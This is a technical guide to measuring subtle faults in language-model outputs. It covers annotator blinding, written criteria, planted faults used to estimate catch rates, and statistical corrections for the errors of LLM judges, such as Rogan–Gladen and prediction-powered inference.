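Annotators who know that an answer came from the fine-tuned model may look harder for missing warnings. The researchers can remove model names, mix answers from the original and fine-tuned models in random order, and give each annotator some of both. A strict annotator then affects both models' results in a similar way. Annotators can still recognize a model by its style, and in this example the fine-tuned model's answers are shorter. After the labelling, the researchers can ask annotators to guess which model wrote each answer and check whether they do better than chance.

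Annotators shouldn't see earlier verdicts either. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,225 data-analysis questions and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to sort many of the wrong answers by type of error. People who couldn't see Codex's choice picked the same type in 81.5% of 200 cases. People who saw the choice and the evidence for it accepted it in 89% of another 200 cases, even though that set deliberately included borderline cases. The comparison isn't exact because the cases were different, but it suggests that people tend to accept a label they have already seen.

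### Written criteria and marked spans

An instruction to flag any answer that "lacks an important warning" is too vague. A better criterion might be "recommends a medicine without naming a common condition that makes it dangerous", followed by an example that counts, one that doesn't and a borderline one. Even familiar words need to be defined this way. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied language models as annotators, using datasets in which "toxic" could mean an attack on a protected group or any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

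Subject experts know which faults matter, but they may need help writing criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts developed the criteria with the programmers, partly because some experts knew too little about language models to do it alone. The experts also grew tired of repetitive tasks, and the team eventually divided the scoring among experts, developers and an LLM judge. This was only one team, but it makes sense to reserve experts' time for the criteria and the difficult cases.

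An annotation form should end with an open question, such as "Is anything else wrong with this answer, even if you can't say exactly what?", because a list of known faults can't include the ones nobody expects. The question lets annotators record a vague doubt like the one some of OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o. If the comments reveal a new kind of fault, the researchers can add a criterion for it. They then need to apply it to a fresh sample or have annotators reread the earlier answers, because annotators weren't looking for that fault before.

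Annotators should also mark the words that contain each fault and, as in translation, how serious it is. Two annotators may flag the same answer about ibuprofen, one because the dose is wrong and the other because there is no warning about ulcers. With only a yes-or-no label, this would count as agreement. A missing warning has no words to mark, so the form needs an "omission" option with space to write what is missing.

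Asking annotators to briefly explain their judgments can reveal that they are judging the wrong thing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a person or a machine had written a text and why they thought so. Readers disagreed about whether formality, spelling mistakes and clarity were signs of a human or a machine author.

### Choosing the annotators

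Clark and colleagues recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five short stories, news articles or recipes. Half of the readers saw a mix of human and GPT-2 texts and identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time. The other half saw a mix of human texts and texts from the much larger GPT-3 and were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

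The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. The best was a practice round of three texts with answers and explanations, but it raised readers' accuracy in identifying the author to only 55%. It more clearly shifted their attention from form to content, which is useful for finding subtle faults. In samples of their comments, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

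Experience made a much bigger difference in a later study. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four didn't use language models for writing, and five used them often.

| | Machine-written articles detected | Human articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
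| Four inexperienced readers | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |
| Five experienced readers | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |

The five experienced readers then read another 240 articles, some of which a model had paraphrased or written to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, although they had received no training or feedback.

The two studies used different texts, so we can't attribute the whole difference between their results to experience. Clark and colleagues cut their texts off soon after 100 words, while Russell and colleagues used complete articles from newer models whose writing has recognisable patterns. But the inexperienced readers in the later study saw the same articles as the experienced ones and did little better than chance. The groups were tiny, but how Russell and colleagues recruited the experienced readers makes the result more convincing. After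 one frequent user did almost perfectly, they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too.

The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones, so confidence is a poor basis for choosing annotators. Even so, one of the five experienced readers detected only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none of those written to avoid detection, because the reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The other four outvoted this reader. They also looked for different clues, such as stock names, unnatural quotations or a lack of specific detail, which probably helped the group.

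Recognising a machine's style is different from finding its mistakes, and Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day might recognise a formulaic conclusion but not notice that the ulcer warning is missing, while a pharmacist might do the reverse. Researchers should therefore test candidates on a trial batch that contains the faults they care about. If they only want to know whether a person or a machine wrote a text, they may no longer need human annotators. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models, given a simple prompt, rival trained detectors on 36,427 documents. However, GPT-4o and o1 did much worse than experienced readers with the prompts that Russell and colleagues tried.

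Annotators also need practice and breaks. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of human- and machine-written news, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when people increasingly chose "fake" by default. Researchers could start with a practice batch and limit sessions to about 30 items, or fewer if the outputs are long. Showing the items in a different random order to each annotator keeps tiredness from affecting the same outputs every time.

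### Double labels and real disagreement

Two annotators should independently label each output in at least part of the sample. Researchers can summarise the agreement with Cohen's kappa, but they should also read the outputs on which the annotators disagree. Labelling every output twice isn't always worthwhile, because a second label costs about as much as a label for a new output, and the new output usually narrows the estimate of a fault rate more. Double-labelling a random fifth of the sample might be enough to show whether the instructions work.

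Disagreement between annotators depends partly on how researchers set up the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two formats. In one, the students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and indicated how much better it was. Two students judged each pair, and the same students used both formats.

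Annotators agreed about as often in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the separate ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. But they disagreed about mostly different items. Only about a quarter of the items that were strongly disputed in one format were also strongly disputed in the other. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so more precise criteria might have given a different result. Still, researchers can't assume that an item is ambiguous just because two people disagreed about it once.

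Removing the hardest cases can make the data look better than it is. When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the roughly 10% of ratings with the largest disagreements, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70. Leaving them out may be reasonable for clean training data, but those cases may be the most important in a study of subtle faults.

After both annotators have submitted their labels, a third person can review each disagreement. If one annotator missed a false date, the reviewer can correct the label. If the instructions were unclear, the researchers can rewrite them and have the affected items relabeled. But if two of five native speakers find a translated request rude and three don't, the result should record that 40% found it rude, rather than the majority label "not rude". Voting worked well in Russell and colleagues' study because each article had a definite author, but there is no single correct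 answer to whether a request is rude.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose a fault occurs in a share $r$ of outputs. The chance that a random sample of $n$ outputs contains none is $(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If a fault occurs in 1% of outputs, a random sample needs 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output, but annotators may miss the fault. If they catch 60% of such faults, each output has only a 0.6% chance of leading them to find one, and the sample has to grow to 498.

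The same calculation applies when annotators find no faults. If annotators with a 60% catch rate read 299 outputs and find none, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1.7%.

Finding one instance of a fault proves that the fault occurs but gives a very poor estimate of how often. If the true rate is 2% and annotators make no mistakes, a random sample of 500 outputs has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 2,000 outputs.

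### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

Researchers can't tell from ordinary annotation how many faults everybody missed. To find out, they can plant outputs with known faults among the others. In the health example, they could take 50 good answers, delete an important warning from each, and have a pharmacist confirm that each edited answer is faulty. If annotators flag 30 of the 50 for the right reason, their catch rate is 60%. Researchers can use the marked spans and written reasons to check this, because an annotator who flags an answer for its tone hasn't caught the missing warning.

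With 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%. The sample needed for the 1% fault could therefore be between about 415 and 650 outputs. With 200 planted faults, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

Planted faults have to be as hard to find as real ones. If the deletions leave awkward gaps in the text, annotators will catch more of them, and the researchers will underestimate how many real faults the annotators miss. Faults that experts found in earlier outputs are more realistic, though the experts may have missed the hardest ones. If researchers add 50 answers with planted faults to 500 ordinary answers, 2% of which are faulty, annotators will encounter faults more than five times as often as usual and might become more alert. Spreading the planted faults over a larger batch helps. Annotators should know that the batch contains some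 planted faults, but not which ones they are, and the researchers must exclude the planted faults when they calculate the real fault rate.

A second reader can raise the catch rate. Two readers who each catch 60% of faults will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but fewer if they tend to miss the same faults, as two LLM judges can. False alarms also add up, so if each reader wrongly flags 3% of good outputs, the pair will wrongly flag up to 6%.

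### False alarms and the Rogan–Gladen correction

When faults are rare, annotators with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more good outputs than faulty ones. The table shows this for 10,000 outputs, 2% of them faulty, with annotators who catch 60% of the faults and wrongly flag 3% of the good outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Good | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
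| Total | 414 | 9,586 | 10,000 |

Annotators flag 4.1% of the outputs, about twice the true fault rate, even though they miss 40% of the faults. Only 120 of their 414 flags (29%) are correct.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, recovers the true rate. If $\theta$ is the true fault rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, annotators will flag a share $p = c\theta + f(1-\theta)$ of the outputs. Solving for $\theta$ gives

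$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.0414 - 0.03}{0.60 - 0.03} = 0.02$$

The researchers have to estimate the catch rate $c$ from planted faults and the false-alarm rate $f$ from outputs that experts have carefully checked and found good. When faults are rare, a small error in $f$ can change the estimated fault rate a lot. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 2% would give a fault rate of 3.7%, while assuming 4% would give about 0.25%. Estimating a 3% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 good outputs. An error in $c$ matters less here, since using 50% or 70% instead of 60% would give a fault rate of 2.4% or 1.7%.

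Having an expert recheck every flag may be cheaper. If the expert confirms 120 of the 414 flags, the researchers can divide 120 by the catch rate of 0.60 to get an estimate of 200 faulty outputs, or 2%. They no longer need to estimate the false-alarm rate, but they have to assume that the expert is right about each flag.

Annotators' mistakes also make it harder to compare two models. If 2% of one model's outputs and 4% of another's are faulty, the same annotators will flag 4.1% and 5.3%, so the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to about 1.1. Researchers then need about 5,400 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, compared with about 1,140 if annotators made no mistakes. Training the annotators may therefore be a better use of money than buying more labels.

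### Correcting an LLM judge with a human sample

An LLM judge can score all 10,000 outputs, and people can label a small sample to correct its results. Xu and colleagues audited their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. Three people labeled 450 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. According to the paper, the judge had passed 225 of these answers and failed 225, although the totals in the paper's table are 229 and 221. The annotators rejected 22 answers that the judge had passed and accepted 9 that it had failed. They agreed with the judge on 93% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.86.

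These figures look excellent, but the judge's pass rate can still be well off. If the 450 answers had come from a collection in which the judge passed 80%, the corrected pass rate would be

$$0.80 \times \frac{203}{225} + 0.20 \times \frac{9}{225} \approx 0.73$$

The totals from the table also give 73%. The judge would have overstated the pass rate by 7 percentage points, and the margin of error due to the size of the audit is about 3 points. The 80% is only for illustration, since the best model in the benchmark scored 48%.

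The right correction depends on how the researchers drew the sample. In the audit, the judge passed 22 of the 238 answers that people considered wrong, or 9%. But the audit contains equal numbers of passed and failed answers, while the imagined collection has four times as many passes as fails, so the judge would have passed 29% of the wrong answers there. Putting the audit's rates for wrong and right answers into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a corrected pass rate of 82%, which is further from 73% than the uncorrected 80%.

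Only one person checked each answer, so some of the 31 disagreements may be human errors. Because the correction treats the human label as the truth, a second label on those answers would have made the correction more trustworthy.

Giving the judge better instructions doesn't remove the need for this work, because it leaves most mistakes uncorrected. Casanova and colleagues tested nine language models as annotators of toxic text and found that definitions, examples and other improvements to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. When they gave the models the wrong definition, the models followed it and remained just as confident. Researchers therefore can't use a judge's stated confidence to check whether they have defined the fault correctly.

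### Prediction-powered inference

If people label a random sample, the researchers can use a simpler method called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the outputs that people haven't labelled, and $m$ is the number of outputs they have labelled. For each labelled output $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The sum divided by $m$ is how much the judge overscores on average, and the formula subtracts this from $\hat p$.

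In another invented example, people label 400 of 10,000 outputs, and the judge passes 80% of the other 9,600. Of the 400 labeled outputs, the judge passes 328 and people accept 300. The judge passes 31 that people reject and fails 3 that people accept, so its pass rate is too high by 28/400, or 7 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 80% − 7%, or 73%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 75%. The judge passed 82% of the sample and 80% of the other outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than usual, and the formula adjusts for this. The margin of error is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take nearly 900 labels instead of 400.

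The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 72% from the same data, with a wider margin of about 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful with planted faults, which are not a random sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a method for dividing the human labels between right and wrong answers to minimize the margin.

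With a weak judge, prediction-powered inference can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge passed 70% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, the margin in the example would grow to about 5.8 points. A tuned version avoids this by limiting the judge's influence:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the pass rate from the human labels, and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the same outputs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original formula, here 75% + (80% − 82%) = 73%, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best $\lambda$ for the weak judge would be about 0.16.

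### Using the same correction for two models

If researchers measure a judge's errors on one model's outputs and use them to correct another model's score, they can rank the two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge passes 95% of right answers from either model, but it passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. Its pass rates are then 72.5% for A and 75.75% for B. If the researchers measure the judge's errors only on A and use the Rogan–Gladen correction for both, they get the correct 70% for A but 74% for B, so the worse model appears to be better.

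*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology, and calculates Youden's J for each model. J is the share of right answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0. On the biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

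The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error in the estimates. At a J of 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before sharing one correction across models, and being cautious about close comparisons even when the J values look similar.

In the health example, the shorter answers might make it easier for the judge to notice missing warnings, or might remove details the judge relies on. If the researchers measured the judge's errors only on the original model, they could mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for an effect of the fine-tuning. People therefore need to label a random sample of answers from both the original and the fine-tuned model.
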